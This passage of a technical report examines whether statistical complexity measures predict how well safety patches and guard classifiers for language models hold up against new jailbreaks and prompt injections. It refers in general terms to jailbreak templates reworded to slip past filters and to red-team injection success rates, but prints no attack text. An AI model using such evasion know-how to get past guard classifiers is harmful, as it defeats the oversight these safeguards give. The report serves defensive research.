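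Critics of Forster and Sober have found cases where AIC selects a hypothesis that fails to extrapolate. Norton is untroubled by these cases because the analysis does not cover a truth outside the models considered. That is a fair defence of AIC, but it does not help a developer deal with an attacker who rewrites the prompt.

Knowing why the phrase matters would help more. If it comes from a jailbreak template people are sharing on a forum, the developer has good reason to expect it in future prompts. But the forum's users will probably change the wording once they notice that a filter blocks it.

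## Why may standard complexity penalties fail for neural networks?

AIC and BIC measure complexity by counting parameters, which is a poor guide to how freely a neural network can fit data. They also assume that one setting of the parameters fits best, that training finds it, and that future inputs come from the same source as the recorded ones. Safety patches usually violate all three assumptions. A better complexity measure could account for how networks learn, but not for attackers who choose their inputs after the patch is in place.

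### Four million parameters and 20 failures

Low-rank adaptation is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The developer leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W + B · A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the update has rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. B and A together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. An update to 64 such matrices has 4,194,304 parameters.

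Suppose a developer uses an update of this size to patch a guard classifier that missed 20 attacks. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, about 8.4 million in total, and BIC adds ln 20 for each, about 12.6 million. The improvement in fit cannot come close to either penalty. If the old classifier gave each attack a 1% chance of being harmful and the patched one gives it 100%, 2 ln L rises by 2 × 20 × ln 100, or 184. If the old classifier gave each attack a one-in-a-million chance, the rise is still only 553. A developer who follows AIC will therefore reject the patch regardless of what the 20 failures show. A hand-written pattern that blocks the same attacks has no fitted parameters, so its improvement in fit carries no penalty.

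In RapidResponseBench, the order was reversed. The fine-tuned guard, a rank-8 update of this kind, did best and clearly beat the pattern rules on unseen variants. Peng and colleagues did train it on far more than 20 examples, using 5,000 to 6,000 attacks, most of them generated, and as many harmless prompts. But if a classifier starts by guessing at even odds, each example can raise 2 ln L by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. Even 12,000 examples could raise it by only about 17,000, so AIC would still reject an update with four million parameters.

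The search behind the pattern rules was also large. A language model tried to write a separate pattern for every recorded attack and every imitation, with up to five attempts at each, and the filter blocked any input that matched one of the resulting patterns. All of this would add to the description length. Specifying one 30-character pattern takes up to 197 bits if each character could be any of the 95 on a standard keyboard, while listing the outcomes of 20 prompts takes only 20 bits.

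### Measuring the freedom a network uses

A parameter count can greatly understate a model's complexity as well as overstate it. Suppose a classifier labels each point x on a line by whether sin(αx) is positive or negative. Its one parameter, α, sets how fast the wave oscillates. Yet any number of points can be placed so that, for every possible labelling, some value of α produces it. AIC would add a penalty of only 2 for this classifier, although a perfect fit to such points would be no evidence that it had learned anything. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* to argue that the number of parameters depends on how someone chooses to write a model down.

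A more direct approach is to measure how closely a model's predictions follow its training labels. In *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Gao and Jojic did this for networks that sort inputs into categories. For two categories, their measure is

df = the sum over all cases i of ∂(predicted probability for case i) / ∂(label of case i)

Researchers estimated a network's degrees of freedom (df) by changing all the labels very slightly, retraining the network from the same starting weights, and recording how far its predictions moved. A model whose predictions don't depend on its data has zero df, while one whose predictions match every label has as many df as there are cases. In simple regression models, df equals the number of parameters, so AIC's usual penalty is correct for them.

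Gao and Jojic measured only four degrees of freedom in a nine-parameter network that had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They attribute the low figure to symmetry between the weights, though the task also has only four possible inputs, so the network had only four predictions to fit. Larger networks trained on artificial data had roughly one degree of freedom per 100 parameters. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom.

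They then compared two versions of AIC, one using the usual parameter count and the other using df. The table shows how closely each version's ranking of different networks matched the cross-validation ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Data | AIC with degrees of freedom | AIC with parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.99 | −0.67 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99 | −0.95 |
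| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 | −0.78 |

The parameter count ranked the networks almost backwards, while the corrected version came close to cross-validation with two training runs instead of five. The networks were small by current standards, and cross-validation tested them on more cases of the same kind, not on attacks.

This correction would change the conclusion about the low-rank patch. Even if every prediction copied its own label, 20 failures could use at most 20 degrees of freedom, so the penalty would be at most 40, well below the gain of 184. But a patch could also achieve that gain by blocking every input, which takes almost no degrees of freedom. Patches therefore still need to be tested on harmless prompts, even with a better complexity measure.

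### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known evidence against counting parameters comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, then trained the same networks again with random labels. The table gives results for networks trained without any of the usual techniques for limiting overfitting.

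| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on new images, true labels | Accuracy on new images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 51% | 11% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76% | 10% |
| Inception, small version | 1,649,402 | 86% | 10% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52% | 10% |

All four networks fitted more than 99% of their training labels, whether the labels were true or random. Between training and new images, Inception's accuracy dropped by 14 points with true labels and by 90 with random ones. Its number of parameters was the same in both cases, so no penalty based only on that number could predict both drops. Because all four networks fitted the true labels almost perfectly, AIC would rank them mainly by size and select the network with one hidden layer, which did worst on new images.

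One possible reply is that a network's effective complexity is low because training can reach only a small part of what the network could represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment counts against the simplest version of this reply, because a training method limited to a few behaviours would not have fitted random labels. Gao and Jojic's measure avoids this objection because it depends on the data as well as the network. In principle, it can be low for a network that learned a real pattern and high for the same network after it memorised random labels.

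Explicit penalties didn't explain the difference either. Weight decay, a standard technique, penalises large weights during training. With weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the training images, Inception classified 89% of new images correctly, only three points more than without them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues concluded that such techniques can help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

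Three years later, Belkin and colleagues described a pattern now called double descent. As they made a model larger, its error on new data first fell and then rose, as statisticians would expect. The error peaked around the size at which the model could just fit all its training data, then fell again as the model grew further, sometimes below its earlier minimum. A penalty that grows steadily with the number of parameters would steer a developer away from these larger models.

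Double descent may partly result from measuring model size badly. In 2023, Curth and colleagues argued that for several of the methods Belkin's team studied, the usual single dip in test error reappears if one counts effective parameters instead of raw ones. But their analysis did not cover deep learning.

None of this disproves the classical theory, whose theorems guarantee good performance on new data when the set of available models is simple enough, but don't imply bad performance when the set is more complex. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more critical of newer accounts in which training succeeds because it picks the simplest of the many models that fit the training data perfectly. They know of no theorem that connects a single model's simplicity to its performance on new data. So a safety patch's small weights or short description are not in themselves evidence that it will generalise.

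### When many settings give the same behaviour

The derivation of AIC treats the log-likelihood near its peak as a parabola, with one best setting of the parameters and a worse fit in every direction away from it. Suppose a patch changes a single weight by the product b · a. If the best change is 6, then 2 × 3 fits as well as 1 × 6, and the peak becomes a ridge. If the best change is 0, either b or a can be zero while the other takes any value. This gives two ridges that cross where both are zero, and no parabola describes the surface there.

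Low-rank updates have this problem on a larger scale. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, as do many other adjustments. For a rank-8 update, these adjustments make 64 parameters per matrix redundant, or 4,096 across the whole patch. These are only 0.1% of the total, so leaving them out of the count would barely change the AIC result. The problem is much worse near a zero update, because A has no effect when B is zero. Even without these redundancies, 20 failures cannot determine four million numbers, so a huge range of settings would fit equally well.

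Statisticians call a model singular when different parameter settings give the same behaviour and no change of coordinates removes the overlap. Ohzeki (2026) explains in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* that the simple forms of AIC and BIC are valid only for regular models, where moving in any direction from the best setting worsens the fit. Deep networks are singular, so BIC's penalty should depend on the learning coefficient, which is generally smaller than the parameter count implies.

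AIC can also underestimate the complexity of a singular model. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2015) gives a simple example of each error. In the first, the possible parameter values lie on a narrow cone in ten dimensions. AIC counts nine parameters, but the correct figure is about 1 if the true value is at the tip. In the second, one item in a long list has an average other than zero, and the analyst must find it. AIC counts only the size of that average as a parameter. If the average is truly zero, the correct penalty grows with the length of the list, because the analyst will pick whichever item looks largest by chance. The developer who chose the best of 50 useless phrases had the same problem, and the correction should have been about six times AIC's.

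Small samples make AIC's correction inaccurate even in regular models. LaMont and Wiggins show that for a normal distribution with a known centre and an unknown spread, the exact correction is N/(N − 2) for N observations, whereas AIC uses 1. The exact correction is about 1.02 for 100 observations, 2 for four, and infinite for two.

Better measures can at least partly correct these errors. LaMont and Wiggins suggest assuming the fitted model is true, then calculating, often by simulation, how much a refitted model would overstate its own performance. This works well in their examples, but for a large language model it could mean repeating the fine-tuning many times.

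### Training that does not maximise likelihood

AIC's correction applies to the parameter values that make the recorded data most probable. Developers often stop training before reaching those values. Peng and colleagues, for example, trained their guard for a single pass through the data. A network that stops early has had less time to fit noise, so a penalty based on its parameter count probably overestimates how much it overfits.

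Limits on the weights have a similar effect. In Gao and Jojic's experiments, stronger weight decay sharply reduced the degrees of freedom, although the number of parameters stayed the same. LaMont and Wiggins capped the combined size of seven parameters and found that the true complexity fell well below 7. Complexity therefore depends on the training method as well as the model. Ohzeki proposes a version of BIC that scores the model and its training procedure together, for networks that have trained for a limited time. The proposal is theoretical and assumes that a smooth function can describe the range of networks that such training produces.

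Preference training departs further from maximum likelihood. In the second stage of Arif and colleagues' prefix patch, the training loss depended only on how a safe reply compared with an unsafe one. Suppose training makes the safe reply 2.7 times less probable but the unsafe one 148 times less probable. The loss still falls, so the training has worked as intended, but the fit is worse if the developer calculates AIC from the probability of the safe replies.

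The developer could instead treat each comparison as a data point and use the likelihood that the model ranks the right reply higher. AIC would then estimate how well the model predicts further comparisons of the same kind. It would not estimate how often the model refuses harmful requests, because a model can rank a refusal above one harmful answer and still produce a different harmful answer.

### When the attacker chooses the next input

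Even a perfect complexity measure would estimate only how a patch performs on more data from the same source as its training data. It gives each patch a single score, but the patch's success rate depends on the attacker. GPT-5.6 stopped nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections but failed against at least 11% of its strongest attacks. No score calculated from the training data alone could have predicted both results.

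Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much can go wrong when the source changes. Leaving aside sampling error, their bound for a classifier h is

error on the new source ≤ error on the old source + ½d + J

Here J, the joint error, is the sum of the error rates on the two sources for the single classifier that minimises this sum. The divergence, d, measures how much difference between the sources classifiers of the kind in use can detect, and ranges from 0 to 2.

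Let h* be that best joint classifier. On an input from the new source, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. On the old source, they disagree no more often than the sum of their error rates there. Ben-David and colleagues define d so that the rate of disagreement can change by at most ½d between the sources. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Suppose the guard makes errors on 2% of old inputs, and the second classifier mislabels 5% of old inputs and 5% of new ones. The divergence is then roughly 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8, and the bound on the guard's new error rate is 92% plus J, which is almost no guarantee. If the second classifier mislabelled 45% of each, the bound would be 12% plus J.

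A large divergence means only that the guard might fail. Fomin could nearly always tell which public dataset a prompt came from, so the divergence between those datasets is probably large, yet Fomin's detector still did fairly well on unfamiliar datasets.

Complexity enters through the sampling error left out above, which is

4 · √((2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

In this formula, m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each source, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. If V is 1,000 and m is 10,000, the term is more than 5, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A better complexity measure might shrink this term, but it would not make new attacks resemble old ones. It also would not help if J is large, which could happen when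 the guard is too small to decode inputs that the main model can decode.

Catching a few of the new attacks helps, because the developer can train on a mixture that gives weight α to the new data and 1 − α to the old. The mixture's error rate then differs from the error rate on the new source by at most (1 − α)(½d + J). A high α reduces this gap but makes the result depend on a small number of examples, so the best α depends on how many new examples there are and how different the sources look. Developers do something close to this in each round of patching. But the bound assumes that the new source stays fixed, and an attacker who meets the updated patch can switch to another source.

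### Robustness can require more data

An attacker who makes only small changes to each input can greatly increase the amount of data a classifier needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple two-class problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each input is a list of D numbers, and each number is a mean of about 1 or −1, depending on the class, plus random noise of size roughly D^(1/4).

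One labelled example is enough to build a classifier that misclassifies at most 1% of ordinary inputs. If an attacker can shift each of an input's D numbers by up to ε, the classifier needs around ε²√D examples. It needs more because noise in the training data leaves small errors in the classifier's weights. These errors mostly cancel out on an ordinary input, but they add up when an attacker shifts each number in whichever direction does harm. Averaging n examples reduces each error to about D^(1/4)/√n. The attack stops working once ε times that amount is below about 1, which happens when n is about ε²√D.

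Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better on this problem. A perfect complexity measure would therefore not help a developer who has too few examples, though it might stop them from trusting the resulting classifier.

Knowing what the attacker can change sometimes makes up for missing data. In a second problem, every input number was either 1 or −1 before the attack. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to resist attack, but first rounding each number back to 1 or −1 removed the need for extra examples because it undid the attacker's small changes. A text filter that corrects deliberate misspellings before classifying a prompt works similarly. Both methods undo only the changes their developers expected.

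Schmidt and colleagues trained a network against attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. It fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly, but it classified only 47% of attacked new images correctly, compared with 87% of ordinary ones. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, found that the extra data used to improve accuracy under attack need not be labelled. They separated the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and changes of answer caused by the attack, and measuring the changes requires no labels. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple problems, more data at first widens the gap in ordinary accuracy between models trained against attacks and models trained normally.

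Robustness may also require more parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that a two-layer network with 2n + D parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of D numbers each. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke that, under certain assumptions about the data, a network needs at least on the order of n × D parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, so that small changes to an input have little effect on the output. For the same images, that is about 154 million parameters. AIC's penalty would be about 1,500 times as large for the smooth fit, so it would heavily penalise a property that helps a model resist small changes to its inputs.

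Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. More and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently smooth model fits its training data with error below the noise level, it must do worse under attack on new data than on the training data.

These results concern small numerical changes to inputs such as images, so their figures for dataset size and parameter count do not carry over directly to rewritten prompts.

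### Overfitting during adversarial training

Networks trained normally on images tend to keep improving on new images as long as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that when training includes attacks, performance on new attacked images can worsen partway through. On CIFAR-10, one network's error rate on new attacked images fell to 43.2%, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on the attacked training images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

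AIC could not have identified when to stop training. The number of parameters is the same throughout training, so the penalty never changes, and AIC would select whichever version fits the training data best, which is usually the last one. Training longer made performance worse on new images that had been attacked. Wider networks generally did better on these images once they were past the size at which double descent begins, although they too became worse late in training.

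Rice and colleagues then tried common remedies for overfitting on a smaller network and tuned each one. For early stopping, they held back 1,000 training images, attacked them, and kept the version of the network that did best on the attacked images.

| Method | Error on attacked new images, final model | Lowest error at any point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Hiding part of each training image | 48.8% | 46.7% |
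| Blending pairs of training images | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 47.1% | 40.2% |

The two penalties on the weights are standard complexity penalties, and both did worse than early stopping. When Rice and colleagues made them strong enough to prevent the late decline, the network could no longer fit the data well. Combining early stopping with the other methods helped little, except for the extra images, which cut the error to about 40%. The figures in the last column are slightly optimistic because they are from the moment in training that scored best on the test images.

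Early stopping worked because the same kind of attack was used on the held-back images as on the training images. Similarly, stopping the fine-tuning of a safety patch when it does best on held-back examples of known jailbreaks should reduce overfitting to those jailbreaks, but it may not help with an unseen family of jailbreaks.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still found this overfitting on CIFAR-10, and it was more severe when the training attacks could make larger changes to the images. The remedies it lists include more varied training data and methods that favour flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the fit. Flatness is one possible measure of complexity, so the failure of the two penalties in 2020 does not rule out better ones.

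The min-max objective of standard adversarial training may be part of the problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the attacker a separate goal, based on how close the network is to choosing a wrong category. In its experiments, this change eliminated the late decline without a complexity penalty.

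## Which complexity measures suit learned models, and do they predict robustness?

Several measures suit neural networks better than a parameter count, because they depend on what a network has learned or on how briefly someone could describe it. But most of them only estimate a network's error on more data from the same source, or put an upper limit on it. In image recognition, they have not reliably predicted ordinary performance or resistance to attacks. No published study appears to have tested whether any of them predicts how well a safety patch will work against attacks it was not built from.

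### Replacing the parameter count

BIC approximates what Bayesian statisticians call the free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives a large-sample formula that also works for singular models, where different settings can produce the same behaviour:

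free energy ≈ n · L + λ ln n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the average training loss at the best setting, and λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, and doubling the formula gives BIC. In a singular model, λ is usually smaller. Singular learning theory is the branch of statistics that studies singular models.

λ describes how quickly good settings become scarce as one demands a better fit. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

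Take the model y = abx plus noise, when y in fact has nothing to do with x. The two parameters are a and b, and the fit is perfect whenever either is zero. Otherwise the excess loss is proportional to a²b². If a and b can each lie between −1 and 1, the share of settings with a²b² below ε is

√ε · (1 + ln(1/√ε))

This share is 5.6% when ε is 0.0001 and 0.79% when ε is 100 times smaller, a fall by a factor of about seven. In a regular two-parameter model, where the excess loss is proportional to a² + b², it would fall by a factor of 100. The main term here is √ε, so λ is 1/2, whereas counting the two parameters would give 1. With 1,000 data points, the penalty λ ln n is 3.5 instead of 6.9.

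The same reasoning applies to low-rank updates, which are the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Watanabe simulated data from a model of this form with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3, then fitted models of every rank from 1 to 6.

| Rank of the fitted model | Parameters | Half the parameters | True λ | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 9.93 |
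| 3 | 36 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 72 | 36 | 17 | 16.53 |

Going from rank 3 to rank 6 doubles the number of parameters but raises λ by only about a quarter. The penalty for giving a patch more rank than it needs should therefore be much smaller than the BIC penalty.

### WBIC and WAIC

The true λ depends on the process that generated the data, which nobody knows in practice. λ is hard to calculate even when that process is known, and finding exact values for very small models was still a research problem in 2026 (*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*).

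Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids the calculation. WBIC is the average of n times the loss over many parameter settings, each sampled with probability proportional to its prior plausibility times e^(−β · n · loss). A small β spreads the samples away from the best fit, which raises this average by about λ/β. Setting β to 1/ln n makes this increase λ ln n, the penalty in the free energy.

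In Watanabe's simulation, WBIC picked the true rank in all 100 data sets. BIC would very probably have done so too, because models of rank 1 and 2 fitted far worse and BIC penalises higher ranks more than WBIC does. The simulation shows that WBIC can be calculated accurately, but not that its better penalty changes which model is chosen.

WBIC is also approximate. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) points out that WBIC omits a correction of (m − 1) ln ln n, where m is the number of directions that tie for the smallest λ. In the example y = abx, m is 2, so with 1,000 data points the omitted correction is 1.9, more than half of the 3.5 penalty.

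A companion measure, WAIC, replaces AIC and estimates the loss on new data:

WAIC = T + V/n

The samples for WAIC use β = 1. T is the training loss of the sampled settings' averaged predictions. V is the sum, over the data points, of the variance in each point's log probability between settings. If settings that fit a log of attacks about equally well give very different probabilities for one prompt, that prompt adds a lot to the penalty. In a regular model, V approaches the number of parameters, as in AIC. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), also by Watanabe, links WAIC to a form of cross-validation.

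For a four-million-parameter patch trained on 20 failures, neither criterion would automatically penalise every parameter. But both rest on large-sample theory, and 20 failures is a small sample. They also need samples from the full range of plausible parameter settings, which would take an enormous amount of computing for a large language model.

### Measuring one trained network

Developers usually want to know about the network they have trained, not every setting it could have had. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version of λ for the neighbourhood of one trained network. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time one halves the tolerated excess loss. Their estimate is

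λ̂ = (n / ln n) · (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

A sampling program shifts the weights at random, with a pull back towards their trained values, and records how much the loss rises. λ is low when the loss rises only a little.

The estimates matched known values in simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ and raised accuracy on new images. Most versions had a training loss near zero, so the loss could not have revealed these differences.

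In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by a fixed amount. Networks with a higher λ needed more possible values, and over much of training the relationship was almost a straight line, with an R² of 0.98. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the points are successive stages in the training of the same models, λ and the number of values needed both rise during training, and the fit leaves out some stages. The study is good evidence that λ tracks compressibility, but it did not test whether λ predicts behaviour on new kinds of input.

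Estimates of λ are also sensitive to the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measured the same trained model repeatedly and found that the estimate changed steadily with how strongly the sampler was pulled towards the trained weights, so two estimates are comparable only if the settings are identical. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the standard sampler can also give plausible but wrong values without warning, while a modified version fails visibly when its steps are too large.

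A developer could still train several versions of a patch, estimate λ for each with the same sampler, and compare the versions that fit equally well. A low value would suggest that the patch does not depend on finely tuned weights, but it would not show that the patch had learned the right rule, because a guard that blocks everything also tolerates changes to most of its weights.

### What a short description guarantees

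Description length leads to a different kind of result, a limit on how much worse a rule can do on new data. Suppose a developer searches through possible filter rules and picks one after seeing n logged prompts. If the prompts are independent and the code for writing rules was fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error − observed error ≤ √((D ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where D is the length of the chosen rule in bits.

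The proof starts with a rule chosen before seeing the data. The chance that its true error exceeds its observed error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). There are at most 2^D rules of length D, so the developer requires this chance to be at most δ/2^D for each rule. Setting the two bounds equal and solving for t gives the limit.

A rule of 40 characters at 8 bits each has D = 320. With 1,000 logged prompts and 95% confidence, the gap between its error rates on logged and new prompts can be up to √((221.8 + 3.0) / 2,000), or about 0.34. A rule that misclassifies 2% of the logged prompts could therefore misclassify up to 36% of new ones. With 20 prompts the formula gives a gap of 2.4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

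If the developer instead tested the finished rule on 1,000 fresh prompts, the bound would not depend on D, and the possible gap would be only 0.04. A bound based on description length is mainly useful when there are too few labelled examples to set any aside for testing.

The guarantee also depends on the code. If the developer had chosen beforehand a code in which this rule took five bits, the limit would have been much tighter. The guarantee works because only a few rules can have short codes, and the developer assigned them before seeing the data.

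For patches written as instructions, the bound on the generalisation gap depends heavily on how the instruction is encoded. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts that treating them all as equally likely makes the usual bounds uninformative when data are few. Encoded this way, a 40-token instruction drawn from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes about 680 bits, which allows a gap of up to 0.49 with 1,000 examples. If a language model could encode the same instruction at three bits per token, because ordinary sentences are predictable, the maximum gap would fall to 0.21.

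PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea. Before seeing any data, the developer fixes a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible classifier. Training then produces a new distribution over classifiers, and the bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from the prior. If the new distribution puts all its weight on a single classifier with prior probability 2^(−D), the divergence is D ln 2, as above.

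### Compressing a fine-tuned patch

An ordinary low-rank patch is far too long for such a bound to be useful. At two bits for each of its 4.2 million parameters, it would need about 2.9 million examples before the simple formula gave a gap below 1. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) produced the first useful bounds for large language models, but low-rank adaptation alone gave a vacuous bound on how often the model's top prediction was wrong. Restricting the update to a much smaller random set of directions made the bound non-vacuous. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended the approach by treating tokens, which are far more numerous than documents, as the data points.

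Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied compression to guard classifiers in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They fine-tuned five guards on four safety benchmarks, using updates with very few adjustable numbers. In the smallest example they describe, Llama Guard 3 8B gets one number per layer, or 32 in all, each rounded to two bits. The numbers take 64 bits, but storing a separate scale for each layer adds 512. Sharing one scale across all layers cuts the total from 576 bits to 80.

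Their bound is equivalent to

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (D ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n

where q is the observed error, p is the true error, and D includes a few extra bits that mark the length of the code. The table applies it at 95% confidence to invented results.

| Size of update | Training examples | Observed error | Highest true error allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
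| 576 bits | 1,000 | 5% | 45% |
| 80 bits | 1,000 | 5% | 17% |
| 80 bits | 20 | 0% | 97% |

Sharing the scale makes the guarantee much stronger with 1,000 examples, but even an 80-bit patch gets almost no guarantee from 20.

Lamb and colleagues got their tightest bounds from the shared-scale method in all 40 combinations of guard, benchmark and error measure. They also found that the complexity of the update affected the bound more than the size of the guard did, which supports making small updates to a capable guard. However, the shared-scale method lost a little accuracy, so choosing a patch by its bound alone would not always select the most accurate one.

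A developer can try several versions without losing the guarantee, provided they add the bits that identify the chosen version, as in the earlier search through 50 phrases.

Three other limits matter more for safety patches. First, the error rate mixes missed attacks with false alarms. If attacks make up 5% of the examples, a guard that lets everything through has an error of 5% and a very short description. Second, the guarantee applies only to the compressed patch, so a developer who releases the uncompressed original has no guarantee for it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises this objection to earlier work of this kind. Third, Lamb and colleagues assume that the prompts, the monitored model's weights and its system prompt stay the same after certification. The examples can include jailbreaks, but if attackers change strategy, or the developer patches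 the system prompt, someone has to certify the guard again on new data.

Similar results exist for other kinds of fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses a reinforcement-learning update to as little as one trainable number. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that, for one type of low-rank update, the gap grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of rank to number of examples. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 would double the gap, and using four times as many examples would cancel that increase.

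### How many bits does a patch need?

A compressed patch is useful only if it still works. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, measured the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The same training data needed different numbers of bits on different base models, and the ranking of data sets by bits needed sometimes changed too. A patch's complexity therefore depends on the base model. This may be why Obidov and colleagues needed only 30 examples, as their models could already refuse.

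Compression sometimes improved the model. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics problems paired with the worked reasoning from other problems. Its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%, but rose to 82.9% after they compressed the update. Compression weakened the few strong directions of the update where the harm was concentrated.

They also tested the models on harder mathematics. The compressed update kept 97% of the base model's accuracy despite its corrupted training data, compared with 44% for an update trained on clean data. This may not be because the update was shorter, since it had also stayed closer to the base model, and simply shrinking an update recovered much of the lost accuracy in the original task. David and colleagues do not claim a general rule. For a safety patch, staying close to the base model could also mean keeping the weakness the patch was supposed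 to fix.

### Flatness

An older idea is that flat solutions generalise well, because weights that can shift without much harm take few bits to specify. Flatness is simple to measure in principle, but the result depends on how the network is parameterised.

The product ab again shows why. Suppose the best value of ab is 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b² wherever ab = 1, so it is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. The second setting looks 50 times sharper, although the model behaves identically. λ is 1/2 in both places, and Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates never alter it. λ is therefore a more principled measure than raw curvature, but not necessarily a better predictor.

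### Do these measures predict performance on new data?

The best-known test of complexity measures is *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020). They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and checked whether more than 40 measures correctly ranked the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy. Several measures based on the size of the weights tended to be higher for networks with smaller gaps, the opposite of what they should predict. Measures based on flatness, including some derived from PAC-Bayes bounds, were among the most successful.

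A complexity measure's average performance over many networks can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared networks that differed in one training setting at a time and looked at each measure's worst case as well as its average. Every measure failed under some change, including those that did well on average. A developer who used one of these measures to choose between two patches would need to know that it works for the way those patches differ.

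*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 1,300 models trained on CIFAR-10. It tested which measures predict the gap between a model's accuracy on attacked training images and its accuracy on attacked new ones. Flatness predicted this gap poorly, and sharper models sometimes had smaller gaps. The most consistent predictor was how steeply the loss changes with the input, rather than with the weights.

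These results need not contradict the evidence that training methods that favour flatness can reduce overfitting to attacks, because a method can improve robustness even if flatness scores don't rank unrelated models correctly. The gap is also an imperfect target, because a model that fails on most attacked training images can have a small gap and still be easy to attack. The attacks in this study were small changes to images, so the results may not carry over to rewritten prompts.

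Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended complexity measures to language models but has not settled whether the measures predict robustness. Lamb and colleagues came closest to studying safety patches, since they fine-tuned real guard models, but their guarantees cover only prompts from the same source.

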